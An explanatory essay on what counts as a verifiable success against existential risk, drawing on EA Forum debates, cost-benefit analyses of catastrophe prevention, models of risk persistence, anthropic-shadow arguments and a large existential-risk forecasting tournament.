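# Legible successes against existential risk: what counts as progress and how to identify it

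## What do people mean by a legible success against existential risk?

An existential risk is the chance that humanity goes extinct, or suffers a collapse or loss of potential from which it never recovers. A legible success against existential risk is work that made such an outcome less likely, in a way that an outsider can check. Since about 2010, a community of researchers, donors and policy advisers has formed around these risks, and its members disagree about whether they can point to even one clear success.

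"Never recovers" is the strict part of the definition. A disaster that harms people worldwide is a global catastrophe whether or not humanity could recover from it. The 1918 influenza pandemic was a global catastrophe but not an existential one, because humanity recovered. So work that saves a great many lives may still do little to reduce existential risk.

Much of the interest in existential risks comes from longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists argue that the future could hold a vast number of people, so even a small reduction in the chance of an existential catastrophe would be very valuable. Most people who call themselves longtermists belong to or came out of effective altruism (EA), a movement begun around 2010 that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good.

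EA also has a large global health wing, and the demand for visible results comes from there. Its stock example is the insecticide-treated bed net, which keeps malaria-carrying mosquitoes off sleeping children. Researchers tested nets by giving them to some villages while others went without for a time, then counting deaths in both. To use invented figures, if 20 of every 1,000 young children die each year in villages without nets and 15 of every 1,000 die in villages with them, nets avert about 5 deaths per 1,000 children a year. A charity that covers 200,000 similar children can then claim about 1,000 deaths averted a year, minus a discount for nets that tear or that families never hang. Nobody can say which children would have died, but even a reader who distrusts the charity's founders can go through the same trials and reach roughly the same number. Nobody can run such a trial on extinction,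 because there is only one humanity and therefore no comparison group.

People in this debate also distinguish object-level work from field-building. Object-level work acts directly on a risk, such as through a defence, a law or a technical fix. Field-building means recruiting, training, funding or persuading other people who may later do object-level work. For house fires, fitting a smoke alarm is object-level work, and holding an open evening for volunteer firefighters is field-building. The open evening may well save more lives, but only if the recruits go on to fight fires.

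A success is legible if someone who does not already share the worker's assumptions can check it. For example, when a plumber stops a leak, anybody can see that the floor is dry. If he says he has prevented a pipe from bursting next January, he may be right, and another plumber who looks behind the wall may agree, but the householder has to take their word for it. That repair is legible only to plumbers, so it helps to specify who a success is legible to. Most claims to have reduced existential risk are also about preventing a future event, and outsiders have to rely on experts to judge them.

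### Where the question came from

The request for examples started out broad, with Gertler (2021) asking in *What are the EA movement's most notable accomplishments?* for help improving a public page on the movement's results. He posted the question on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. He did not want the page to claim credit for the work of people only loosely tied to EA, or to confuse funding a programme with solving a problem. Some replies named results that anyone could count, such as the thousands of corporate pledges campaigners had won to give up eggs from caged hens, and a ballot that had doubled Zurich's development aid. The replies about AI safety instead listed a book (Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*), some conferences, an open letter, several new organisations and, in a later comment, the citation count of a research paper.

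One user who replied to Gertler wanted sources on EA's part in founding the field of AI safety that would persuade readers who don't already trust the movement, which is in effect a request for legibility. Another, Jonas Vollmer, pointed out that many of the examples were outputs or outcomes rather than impacts. A third user illustrated the difference with a donation, which is an outcome when it reaches a charity but does no moral good until the charity does something that benefits someone.

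Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *Longtermist EA needs more Phase 2 work*, made a related complaint about longtermists. In Phase 1, a group acquires resources and works out what to do, and in Phase 2 it uses those resources to do it. He thought a very large share of the community's effort was going into Phase 1, which has no impact on its own, and he asked for more work that would be good even if the community disappeared. That condition helps tell the two phases apart, since Phase 2 work, such as installing smoke alarms, stays useful after the group that did it dissolves.

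Sympathetic readers had trouble meeting the request. A commenter on *Longtermist EA needs more Phase 2 work* asked for Phase 2 activities in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) that looked more promising than gathering more capable people and better ideas. Writing a textbook did not seem to qualify. A United Nations division to monitor computing power would qualify, but the commenter thought it would be very hard to achieve. Prizes for alignment research would probably produce more posts on the community's forums and have little direct effect on anyone outside it.

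Around 2022, an EA Forum user asked for EA's biggest legible achievements against existential risk, having failed to think of a good answer when someone on Twitter posed the question. It covered AI, biological and nuclear risk, technical and governance work, and even work that helps only indirectly. The user could think of more field-building, more money and somewhat clearer concepts, but excluded these as precursors to real work. The user wanted a project that a layman could recognise as significant within ten seconds, and thought that global health and plenty of movements outside EA had such projects. The user also acknowledged that years of illegible work might still be the best plan.

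In February 2023 another user posted a narrower question, which drew more attention. The user asked for the best examples of object-level work that had concretely and legibly reduced existential risk and that the longtermist EA community had done or at least inspired. The user imagined a sceptical friend who doubts that people can improve the long-run future by deliberately looking for ways to reduce existential risk.

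The imagined friend helps explain why the question excluded some successes. It left out historical cases in which people who happened to be in the right place lowered the risk out of a general wish to do good. Such people may have done more for humanity than any longtermist, but their luck does not show that others can find such chances by looking for them. The question also excluded achievements like persuading many people to take existential risk seriously, which the asker considered neither object-level nor concrete. The friend could accept that thousands of people now worry about extinction and still want to know what any of them had done about it.

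These exclusions make the test harsher than it looks. Diplomats, astronomers and vaccine researchers who had never heard of longtermism could have reduced existential risk a good deal, and none of that would count as an answer to the 2023 question. A short list of answers is therefore evidence about one community's record, but only weak evidence of whether anyone can reduce these risks.

### The answers people gave

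Between them the two questions drew about a dozen suggestions:

- research that maps the ways advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, including a review by the AI company DeepMind;
- interpretability research, which tries to work out what is going on inside AI models;
- the safety and governance teams at most of the major AI companies;
- structured access, where a company lets people use a model through a controlled service and keeps the model itself;
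- research on the misuse of AI, some of whose authors later took jobs at AI companies;
- *Future Proof*, a report from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which one user credited with influencing UK policy, citing the passage on the risks of artificial general intelligence in the government's National AI Strategy;
- *Our Common Agenda*, a 2021 report by the UN Secretary-General that uses longtermist language and proposes institutions to represent future generations;
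- plans to feed people after a nuclear winter or a collapse of the electricity supply;
- the earlier adoption of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training AI on people's judgements of its output;
- software that tells earthquakes from secret nuclear tests;
- a University of Pennsylvania ranking that, by one user's account, put two longtermist institutes above Chatham House and RAND for influence on AI;
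- a 2015 open letter on safe and beneficial AI with over 8,000 signatures, and the AI principles and research centres that followed.

An outsider can confirm that nearly everything here exists. Anyone can open the British strategy and find the passage, for example. But the passage lowered existential risk only if officials did something because of it, their action changed how somebody built or used AI, and that change made a catastrophe less likely. The replies mostly documented the start of such a chain and left readers to infer the rest. A think-tank ranking is even further from showing that risk fell, because it measures influence but not what the influence achieved.

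The person who suggested the earthquake software was unusually frank about the gaps in the case for it. Under a US Air Force contract, they had trained neural networks on seismometer readings so that the Air Force and the UN could detect secret nuclear tests. They did not know whether their part of the project had strengthened the deterrent. They also doubted that a war between Iran and Israel, the one they mainly had in mind, would threaten humanity's survival unless it set off a global war. And they had done the work before they heard of EA, so it would not have qualified under the stricter 2023 question.

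The user who proposed most of the AI items first warned that the field had not settled on its basic concepts, that the danger came from systems more powerful than any that then existed, and that research in any field often takes years to help anyone visibly. Another user replied that longtermist money and talent had helped DeepMind and OpenAI to grow, and might have brought a catastrophic AI some years closer. Others thought this case could be made, but not easily, because less careful people might have founded similar companies a few years later. Unlike with bed nets, people disagreed about whether the net effect was to lower the risk or raise it.

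The person who asked the 2023 question told the AI answerer that it was hard to tell whether any of these things had actually reduced existential risk, and added that this might be because they didn't understand well enough how AI would cause a global catastrophe. The other asker liked several replies but had the same difficulty with human feedback. This asker already accepted most of the arguments for AI risk but felt unequipped to judge how much the technique mattered, and wondered whether specialists would find it legible. The user who had suggested it knew of no great public discussion of it. Both askers sympathised with the cause and wanted to be convinced, so the imagined sceptic would presumably have been harder to convince.

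One commenter on the shorter question described EA's record in a way that fits most of the replies. EA had legible achievements in neighbouring areas, such as a highly cited paper on Covid-19, but none was clearly linked to a lower existential risk. It had also done useful field-building and conceptual work, which outsiders cannot easily assess. It lacked achievements such as a signed treaty, a national ban on gain-of-function research (experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger abilities) or a working technical defence.

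Part of the difficulty is the request itself, which can exclude useful work. *What are the best examples of progress in AI Safety research* asked the alignment researcher Paul Christiano a similar question, whether technical research helps directly or only through second-order effects. He replied that the two are hard to separate, because nobody will deploy today's safety algorithms directly on the systems that matter. Their main use is to speed up the development of later algorithms and give researchers practice. By that account, much genuine technical work looks like preparation, and a strict demand for object-level results will exclude it along with recruitment drives. Some results may also be kept secret. A commenter on the 2023 question suspected that some relevant work could be an information hazard (knowledge too dangerous to publish) and conceded that such work would not be very legible.

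### What to make of a thin list

The 2023 question also started an argument about longtermism itself. One commenter said they were very sceptical of longtermism in practice because of the lack of clear, demonstrable progress and the difficulty of making or showing any. They thought EA might be doing real harm if it shifted its attention from measurable problems in global health to critical problems that nobody can reliably affect. *Why haven't we seen a promising longtermist intervention yet* later raised a similar challenge.

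A second commenter thought the thin list was about what one should expect. The commenter suggested that movements probably begin by raising awareness and gathering people, and achieve concrete wins later, but admitted to not having researched this. The wins would probably be policy changes, which need people in senior posts, and most longtermists were young and had not reached such posts. The sceptic did not accept this explanation, because longtermism had been part of EA almost from the beginning and many of EA's senior leaders were longtermists.

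They also disagreed about numbers. Longtermists sometimes put this century's existential risk at a figure like 17%, and use it to argue that nothing matters more than working on the problem. The sceptic thought that a movement willing to rely on such a figure, but unable to measure how much its own work lowers it, should at least reconsider its approach. The defender replied that nobody can measure a fall in the risk of something that can happen only once, and was happy to give up the figure too. The defender thought it was enough to say that the risk is not negligible and that people can meaningfully reduce it. This position is consistent, but the sceptic wanted evidence for the second claim.

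The sceptic then asked whether anything could change the defender's mind. The defender thought it unlikely but named two arguments that might. One is that longtermism is fanatical, meaning that it lets tiny chances of enormous gains outweigh everything else. The other is that people are clueless about the distant effects of their actions, which the defender thought would be a problem for global health work as well. The defender did not name a continued shortage of concrete wins, expecting longtermists to become more effective with time because the stakes were so high and the movement was so new.

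## What must a project show to count as a success?

A hypothetical charity plans to protect a country against a very deadly pandemic by stockpiling respirators (tight-fitting masks that filter the air) for the essential workers who keep the power, water, food and hospitals going. The idea is realistic. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* lists better protective equipment among the ways the US government could reduce biological risk.

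For the stockpile to lower existential risk, five things have to happen in order:

1. Activity: the charity's staff compare designs and meet officials.
2. Output: they produce a tested design and a costed plan.
3. Adoption: someone with the power to act takes the plan up, in this case a health ministry that buys three million respirators.
4. A changed path to catastrophe: when the pandemic comes, people who would have stayed at home keep the water running.
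5. Lower risk: because the water keeps running, a permanent collapse is less likely.

Most projects that claim success show only output or adoption. A charity controls its own output and can count it. Adoption is harder to achieve, but it leaves a public record, such as a purchase contract or the passage on artificial general intelligence in Britain's AI strategy. There is no similar record of whether adoption changed the path to catastrophe, because the catastrophe hasn't happened. Showing such a change requires exercises or models, and few people pay for those after adoption.

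Adoption is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the ministry has a 1 in 2 chance of buying the respirators, the respirators then have a 1 in 2 chance of reaching the workers in time, and keeping those workers at their posts has a 1 in 10 chance of making the difference between recovery and permanent collapse. Before the charity starts, its plan has a 1 in 40 chance of making that difference if the pandemic comes. The ministry's purchase raises that chance to 1 in 20. The charity can now prove adoption, but the biggest doubt, whether keeping the workers at their posts would make the difference, is as big as before.

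### Six criteria

A legible success has to reach the end of this chain in a way that an outsider can follow. That gives six criteria:

1. The work is object-level.
2. Its backers have stated how it blocks a path to existential harm, and not only to ordinary harm.
3. Something observable changed.
4. An outsider can check it.
5. The sign is right after side effects, so that the project lowers the risk on balance.
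6. The effect lasts.

Buying respirators is object-level work, and a fellowship for future pandemic planners is not. Research is harder to classify. In his reply in *What are the best examples of progress in AI Safety research*, Paul Christiano suggested asking which techniques people would use today if AI suddenly advanced much faster than expected. The same question works for pandemics. If one began tomorrow, hospitals would use the respirators already bought, but they could use a prototype only if a factory could copy it fast enough.

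The path to existential harm needs spelling out because respirators are useful in any bad flu season. The charity would have to describe something much worse, perhaps an engineered virus so lethal that workers refuse to leave home, after which power and water fail in many countries and the survivors cannot rebuild. The gap between the two kinds of harm can be very wide. Shulman and Thornley cite estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next 100 years at about 5%, but the existential risk from nuclear war at about 0.1%. On those figures, someone who prevents a nuclear war has prevented a global catastrophe, but has only about a 1 in 50 chance of having prevented an existential one. (A nuclear war might also leave humanity more exposed to other dangers, which would raise that figure somewhat.)

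An observable change has to be more than an announcement. The ministry could hold unannounced drills before and after the purchase, and find that the share of waterworks staff who can put on a working, well-fitted respirator within an hour has risen from 10% to 80%. Outsiders can check much of this. A journalist can count the crates, and an independent laboratory can test the filters. But nobody can observe in advance whether an engineer will leave her family during a plague to run a pumping station, and how much that would lower existential risk can only be estimated. The project therefore becomes less legible towards the end of the chain.

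Side effects could make a project increase existential risk overall. The ministry might treat the stockpile as a reason to cut its vaccine budget, or feel safe enough to allow riskier experiments in its laboratories. *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad 2023) notes the same worry about asteroid defence. Ord and others who think existential risk is high doubt that anyone should research ways to deflect asteroids, because miners and armies would probably use the technology too, and they might be more likely to send an asteroid towards Earth than away from it.

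A project that reduces risk can still do less than its backers claim, because defences overlap. Shulman and Thornley suppose that an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people this decade, and that such an outbreak has a 10% chance of becoming an existential catastrophe, which makes the overall risk 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and an early-warning network would halve the second. Either one alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but whichever came second would remove only a quarter of a point. Two charities that each claimed half a point would therefore overstate their combined effect by a quarter of a point.

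Finally, a stockpile that would have saved the waterworks in its first year may be useless in its fifteenth because straps degrade and filters expire, or a new government may have sold it.

Failing some criteria is worse than failing others. A project that raises existential risk instead of lowering it has made things worse, however well it meets the other criteria. A project that fails only because outsiders can't check it may still be a real success, but a sceptic has no reason to count it as one.

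### Does a success have to be new?

Some people want to add further conditions. In December 2025 an EA Forum user asked why longtermists had not yet come up with a promising intervention, and set four conditions for one. It had to be promising, with strong evidence and reasoning behind it, and actionable, meaning that people could realistically do it now or soon. It also had to be novel, meaning that someone associated with longtermism first proposed it after 2017, when the philosopher William MacAskill suggested the word "longtermism". Finally, it had to be genuinely longtermist, meaning that people would not want to do it anyway for the sake of the near future.

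The user found that each of the usual candidates failed at least one condition. People have pursued economic growth and moral progress for centuries, and both bring benefits within a lifetime. Settling space is a very long-term project, but waiting another century before spending heavily on it would do little harm. "Patient philanthropy" means investing donations for a century or more. The user objected that such funds would own between 40% and 100% of society's wealth within 500 years, and that saving money does not determine what to spend it on.

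Work on existential risk failed the novelty condition because the philosopher Nick Bostrom had written about the subject in 2002 and Derek Parfit had discussed the value of future lives in 1984. The user objected that longtermists had presented an old idea as new and had asked philanthropists to change course before having any new, practical advice. The user had nothing against the work itself and was enthusiastic about NASA's planned asteroid-hunting telescope.

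One commenter replied that people often have an idea long before they coin a word for it, and that the many existing interventions against existential risk were the answer to the question. Another argued that longtermism can re-rank known interventions without inventing any. Suppose a donor thinks that extra money does the most good in global development if one ignores the distant future. The donor then comes to believe that future people matter a great deal, and moves the money to existing work on preventing engineered pandemics. A third commenter compared this with the GLP-1 drugs, which doctors already prescribed for diabetes, but the discovery that they also cause weight loss still mattered.

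The user accepted part of this, agreeing that if a new idea gave people reason to double their spending on asteroid defence, the extra spending would count as a novel intervention. But the user thought all the persuasive arguments for such changes were older than the word "longtermism". That may be a fair criticism of how longtermists promoted themselves, but it is a poor reason to reject a success. If the respirators prevent a collapse, they should count as a success even though hospitals have used masks for a century.

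*Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) describes a modest version of longtermism that also makes a shortage of new interventions less surprising. The standard argument for longtermism, they say, shows only that certain people (philanthropists, some policymakers, and talented people choosing careers) should direct far more resources to known technological dangers. It would still hold if there were no other good way to improve the far future. Most attempts to influence events thousands of years away look intractable because nobody can predict their effects. Preventing extinction is an exception because extinction is permanent. Greaves and Tarsney think there are somewhat more options, such as better forecasting, but warn that the "longtermist" label can make hopeless projects look as good as work on these risks.

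"Promising" and "actionable" are sensible conditions for a proposal but add little once a project is finished. By then the project has proved doable, and people can judge it by its results.

### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies

The condition that near-term concerns should not already justify the work would exclude most efforts against existential risk. Shulman and Thornley show why by applying the method that US agencies use for road safety. They consider a ten-year programme of pandemic defences, nuclear risk reduction and AI safety research. Their calculation covers catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people, and they choose cautious figures:

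- The programme costs less than $400 billion and cuts the chance of such a catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
- With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in the catastrophe. The programme therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points, which over 330 million people comes to roughly 181,500 lives.
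- The Department of Transportation's lowest value for preventing one death is $7 million, which makes the benefit about $1.27 trillion.
- Because the benefit might arrive only at the end of the decade, they discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion.

The benefit exceeds the cost even if the government counts only Americans who are already alive, in which case the benefit is about $517 billion. People can therefore support the programme without caring about future generations.

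The weak point in Shulman and Thornley's argument is the estimate that the programme would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. They ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds like ours, and claim that the programme would avert a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. They call this a low bar, and think 0.5 points is a better estimate. But on their cautious figures, the programme would not pay for itself if the true reduction were below about 0.06 points. They calculate what a reduction would be worth, but give no new evidence to a sceptic who doubts that such work reduces the risk at all.

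Ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out a few things that a longtermist would want, which Shulman and Thornley call pure longtermist goods. The main example is refuges, large shelters whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. Refuges would save few of the people alive today, so they look like poor value by the usual method. But if Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each for the sake of future generations, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on such goods. Shulman and Thornley think this would be enough to build extensive refuges, though the papers they cite on refuges date from 2015, so refuges would fail the December 2025 novelty condition.

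It would be odd to count near-term benefits against a project. A respirator stockpile that also saves lives in ordinary pandemics is more valuable and more likely to keep its funding.

### Should motives matter?

The 2023 forum question was limited to work that longtermists had done or inspired. That restriction suits a test of one community's record, but it makes no sense for finding out whether humanity is safer. A respirator works equally well whether a minister bought it to protect future generations or to win the next election.

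Shulman and Thornley argue that self-interest is enough to justify much of the work, so people with ordinary motives will probably supply some of the successes. They still see a role for longtermists. A safer world is in nearly everyone's interest, but campaigning for one places a heavy burden on the campaigner, who receives only a small share of the benefit. People willing to take on that burden for others can start a programme that everyone would have wanted anyway. How much credit they deserve depends on what would have happened without them.

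Motives can also affect what people build. A ministry planning only for flu may stockpile a cheaper mask that would fail against the worst pathogens, and the stockpile would then no longer block the path to existential harm.

### How long does the effect have to last?

A project can have a lasting effect by keeping the risk down for a long time, or by getting humanity through a dangerous period with a long future after it.

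Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, defines a project's persistence as how long it keeps the risk down. A law that limits computing power for AI might persist for five years, until the next government repeals it, while a shield in space against asteroids might work for thousands. In his example, humanity faces a 0.2229% risk of extinction each year for a century, or about one in five over the century, and 0.01% a year after that. If the universe lasts 10,000 years, halving the risk for just five years raises humanity's expected future from about 5,117 years to 5,145, a gain of 28.6 years of a world like ours. So a stockpile that works for ten years and then expires could still be a success, as long as its backers claim only those ten years. Muñoz Morán is suspicious of claims that effects last much longer, because politics and technology change and because someone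 else would probably have done something similar eventually.

Most of that gain comes from the safer years after the first century. Thorstad examines what happens without them. He starts from Ord's simple model, in which every century of human life has the same value and the same risk of extinction, and nothing of value follows extinction. Suppose the risk is 20% per century and a project cuts it to 18% for this century only. Humanity's chance of surviving the century rises by two percentage points. If humanity survives, it gets this century and can expect four more, so the project's expected value is 2% of five centuries, or a tenth of a century.

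If the risk is instead only 2% and a project cuts it to 1.8%, humanity's chance of survival rises by 0.2 percentage points, but survivors can expect fifty centuries, so the project is again worth a tenth of a century. Both examples are relative reductions, which remove a given fraction of the risk. *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk part 1* contrasts them with absolute reductions, which subtract a fixed amount. An absolute reduction is worth less when the risk is high. Cutting the risk from 20% to 19% is worth a twentieth of a century, while cutting it from 2% to 1% is worth half a century.

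A tenth of a century of all human life is a great deal, but it isn't astronomical. In this model, even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century. If the risk is 20% per century and a project cuts it by a tenth, to 18%, in every future century, the gain is still only five-ninths of a century. Thorstad concludes that people who think the risk is high cannot assume that reducing it has astronomical value.

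Thorstad thinks the best solution is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that the risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Suppose the risk is 20% this century, 20% next century, and 0.1% per century after that. Cutting this century's risk to 18% raises the chance of surviving both centuries from 64% to 65.6%. If humanity survives them, it can expect 999 more centuries, so the extra 1.6% chance is worth about 16 centuries. The table gives Thorstad's results for the same cut under other assumptions, in centuries of human life gained.

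| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

So the value is very large only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is tiny. Thorstad considers three reasons to expect this and finds none convincing. The first is that humanity will grow wiser, but he says the people who hope for this give few details of how it would happen. The second is an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which richer societies spend more on safety. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, when most people who worry about existential risk blame new technology, and that its result depends on societies spending their money optimally. The third is that humanity will spread to other planets. That would help against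 asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks at only 1 in 10,000 this century, compared with 1 in 6 for existential risk as a whole, and people could carry an engineered virus to Mars.

Thorstad sets aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage the other risks. He says the question is too large for one paper, but some longtermists are hoping for this outcome.

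Thorstad's critics reply that nobody needs to be sure that safety is coming. *Extinction risk and longtermism* describes a 5% or 10% chance as reasonable. On Thorstad's figures, a project is worth 16 centuries if safety is coming and a tenth of a century if it isn't. A 10% chance of safety therefore gives the project an expected value of about 1.7 centuries, seventeen times its value with no hope of safety. When a commenter asked why 5% and not 0.5% or 50%, the writer called it a subjective judgement but felt confident that 0.5% was too low. Another commenter complained that critics of longtermism do not allow for the chance that their own models are wrong.

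Thorstad answers this kind of reply by saying that people should argue at length for a strong and implausible claim before they give it a substantial probability. His critics don't find the claim as implausible as he does. The reply works if one grants the 10% probability, but the large values then depend on a number that no outsider can check. If the respirators cut this century's risk from 20% to 18%, they did so regardless of who is right about later centuries. Whether we live in a time of perils does matter to a donor choosing between respirators and bed nets.

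## How can anyone tell that existential risk has fallen?

Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence that existential risk is low, and even weaker evidence that anyone has lowered it. Suppose a treaty halved the annual chance of extinction from 0.2% to 0.1%. That would be an enormous success, because the risk over a century would fall from about 18% to 9.5%. But humanity's chance of surviving the first fifty years would be about 95.1% if the treaty worked and 90.5% if it did nothing. Surviving those years would therefore be only weak evidence that the treaty worked, since survival would be only about 1.05 times as likely with a working treaty as with an ineffective one.

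A historian who started out undecided would now be 51% sure that the treaty had worked. They would have to wait about 2,300 years to become 91% sure from survival alone.

### The anthropic shadow

Some researchers would say that even 1.05 is too generous, because anyone alive to look back over the fifty years will find that humanity survived, however dangerous the period was. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) applies this argument to natural dangers such as asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. Scientists estimate these risks from how often such events happened in the past, but nobody can find an event in their own past that would have prevented them from existing. The paper concludes that scientists systematically underestimate how often the worst catastrophes happen.

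An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 1,000 planets with early life each have a 50% chance of a giant impact during some long era, and nine in ten giant impacts destroy all life. About 500 planets escape, and another 50 are hit but recover. Intelligent life eventually evolves on those 550 planets, and only 50 of them, or 9%, have a giant crater from that era. Geologists who took 9% as the chance of an impact would underestimate it by a factor of more than five.

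Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that nobody could discover such a catastrophe in their own past but denies that this biases estimates based on the historical record. The same planets show one way the bias can disappear. Suppose a geologist finds no crater and wonders whether she lives in the dangerous galaxy above or in a quiet one where the chance of an impact is 10%. Of 1,000 planets in each galaxy, 500 in the dangerous one and 900 in the quiet one end up with geologists and no crater. Her situation therefore favours the quiet galaxy by a ratio of 1.8, the same ratio she would get if she ignored selection. The ratio shrinks to about 1.09 only if she takes her own existence for granted, ignoring that quiet galaxies produce more geologists, and philosophers disagree about whether she should do that.

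Geologists can avoid this dispute for asteroids by counting craters on the Moon, which has been under much the same bombardment but where nothing had to survive for the craters to be counted. No such record exists for engineered viruses or AI. But the dispute makes almost no difference to the historian of the treaty. The ratio is 1.05 if the historian's own existence counts as evidence and exactly 1 if it doesn't, so the historian needs other evidence either way.

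### Splitting the risk into steps

One substitute for measuring a risk directly is to split it into steps and measure at least one of them. Suppose there is a 2% chance that somebody releases an engineered pathogen this decade, a 50% chance that defences then fail, and a 10% chance that humanity never recovers if defences fail. Multiplying these gives an existential risk of 0.1%. If better ventilation and faster vaccines cut the chance that defences fail to 40%, the risk falls to 0.08%.

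Differences this small are awkward to express in percentages, so people often use basis points. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, or a chance of 1 in 10,000. In the example, the risk starts at 10 basis points and the project removes 2. With about 8 billion people alive, removing one basis point of extinction risk saves 800,000 lives in expectation, not counting future generations.

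Anyone who quotes a figure in basis points also has to say what period it covers. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, criticizes longtermists for focusing on cumulative risk, which adds up over a very long future, when they should look at the risk in each period. The two can differ greatly. If the risk is 20% in every century, humanity has practically no chance of lasting a million years. Reducing that million-year risk by one basis point would require bringing the risk below 0.1% a century and keeping it there for ten thousand centuries. Reducing this decade's risk by one basis point is a much smaller achievement.

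The chance that defences fail is the easiest of the three terms to measure. Engineers can release harmless particles in a building and see how far they spread, and a health ministry can hold a surprise exercise and time how long its laboratories take to identify a sample. The chance of an attack is harder to measure, because there have been few serious biological attacks and intelligence agencies rarely discuss the plots they know about. Nobody can measure the chance that humanity never recovers. Historians can study how societies recovered from plagues and wars, but those societies usually had neighbours that had not collapsed.

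A charity that has measured only the middle term can still make a useful claim, because cutting the failure rate from 50% to 40% removes a fifth of the risk from such attacks, whatever the other two numbers are. But the number of basis points removed depends on all three. If the chance of never recovering is 0.1% instead of 10%, the same project removes only a fiftieth of a basis point. Donors therefore need all three numbers to compare pandemic defences with work on AI, though they can often use the failure rate alone to choose between two ways of stopping the same attack.

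Even the claim to have removed a fifth of the risk assumes that the defences improved against attacks that could cause an existential catastrophe. Suppose that nine in ten attackers are amateurs, and only the tenth could make a pathogen from which humanity would never recover. If the defences got better at stopping only the amateurs, the average failure rate could fall to 40% without any change in existential risk. A skilled attacker who knows about the defences can also choose a pathogen that gets around them.

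### Asking forecasters

When people can't measure a term, they turn to experts and practised forecasters for an estimate. The best-known attempt is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who have a record of accurately predicting events up to two years away. Over four stages, they answered 172 questions, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another. The institute offered bonuses for persuasive reasoning and for predicting other participants' forecasts.

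The institute published the results in 2023, and summarised them on the EA Forum in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The two groups were far apart:

| Chance by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Human extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

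People within each group disagreed even more. Among the superforecasters, the highest estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. Forecasters also disagree about which risks are largest. The median superforecaster thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely to cause extinction as engineered pathogens, whereas Toby Ord puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics at about 30 times the risk from nuclear war.

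Neither group is clearly more reliable. About 42% of the experts had attended an EA meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the expert sample probably included unusually many people already worried about extinction. One commenter on the announcement also suspected that the experts who joined such a strange project were unusually open to strange ideas. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. But the superforecasters had earned their reputation on short-range questions, few of which concerned anything as rare as a global catastrophe.

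Very few participants changed their minds during four months of discussion, even though they could earn money by persuading others. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially when the right answer would not be known soon. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. Some participants gave more mundane explanations. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the details by then, and another doubted that they had ever changed their mind in a comment thread.

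The institute analysed the 38 questions that had answers by September 2025 in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters and experts had been almost equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. Participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so these results give outsiders little reason to trust one side over the other about the rest of the century.

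The experts did forecast AI progress better than the superforecasters. On average, they gave a 24.6% chance to the progress that AI systems made on four tests, while the superforecasters gave it 9.7%. Superforecasters also gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad when it did, in July 2025. These results count against the superforecasters' views on how fast AI would improve, but they are much weaker evidence about whether AI will kill everyone, because someone can predict the speed correctly and still be wrong about the danger. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030.

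The tournament was not designed to detect whether a project had worked, and it would be very imprecise for that purpose. The gap between 6% and 1% is 5 percentage points, while the $400 billion programme that Shulman and Thornley proposed would, on their cautious figures, cut the risk of a vast catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Even if the same people gave a lower median in 2032, that would not prove the world had become safer, because they might instead have learned that it had never been as dangerous as they thought.

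### Questions that nobody will ever settle

Forecasting tournaments normally reward people for accuracy, which is little use when the answer won't be known until 2100, if ever. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) proposes also scoring forecasters on how well they predict one another's judgements, including judgements about which safety measures would help most. Its main method is reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues introduced in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). Organisers randomly divide forecasters into groups and reward each person for coming close to another group's forecast. Because the groups cannot confer, a sensible strategy is to work out what the evidence suggests and assume the others will do the same.

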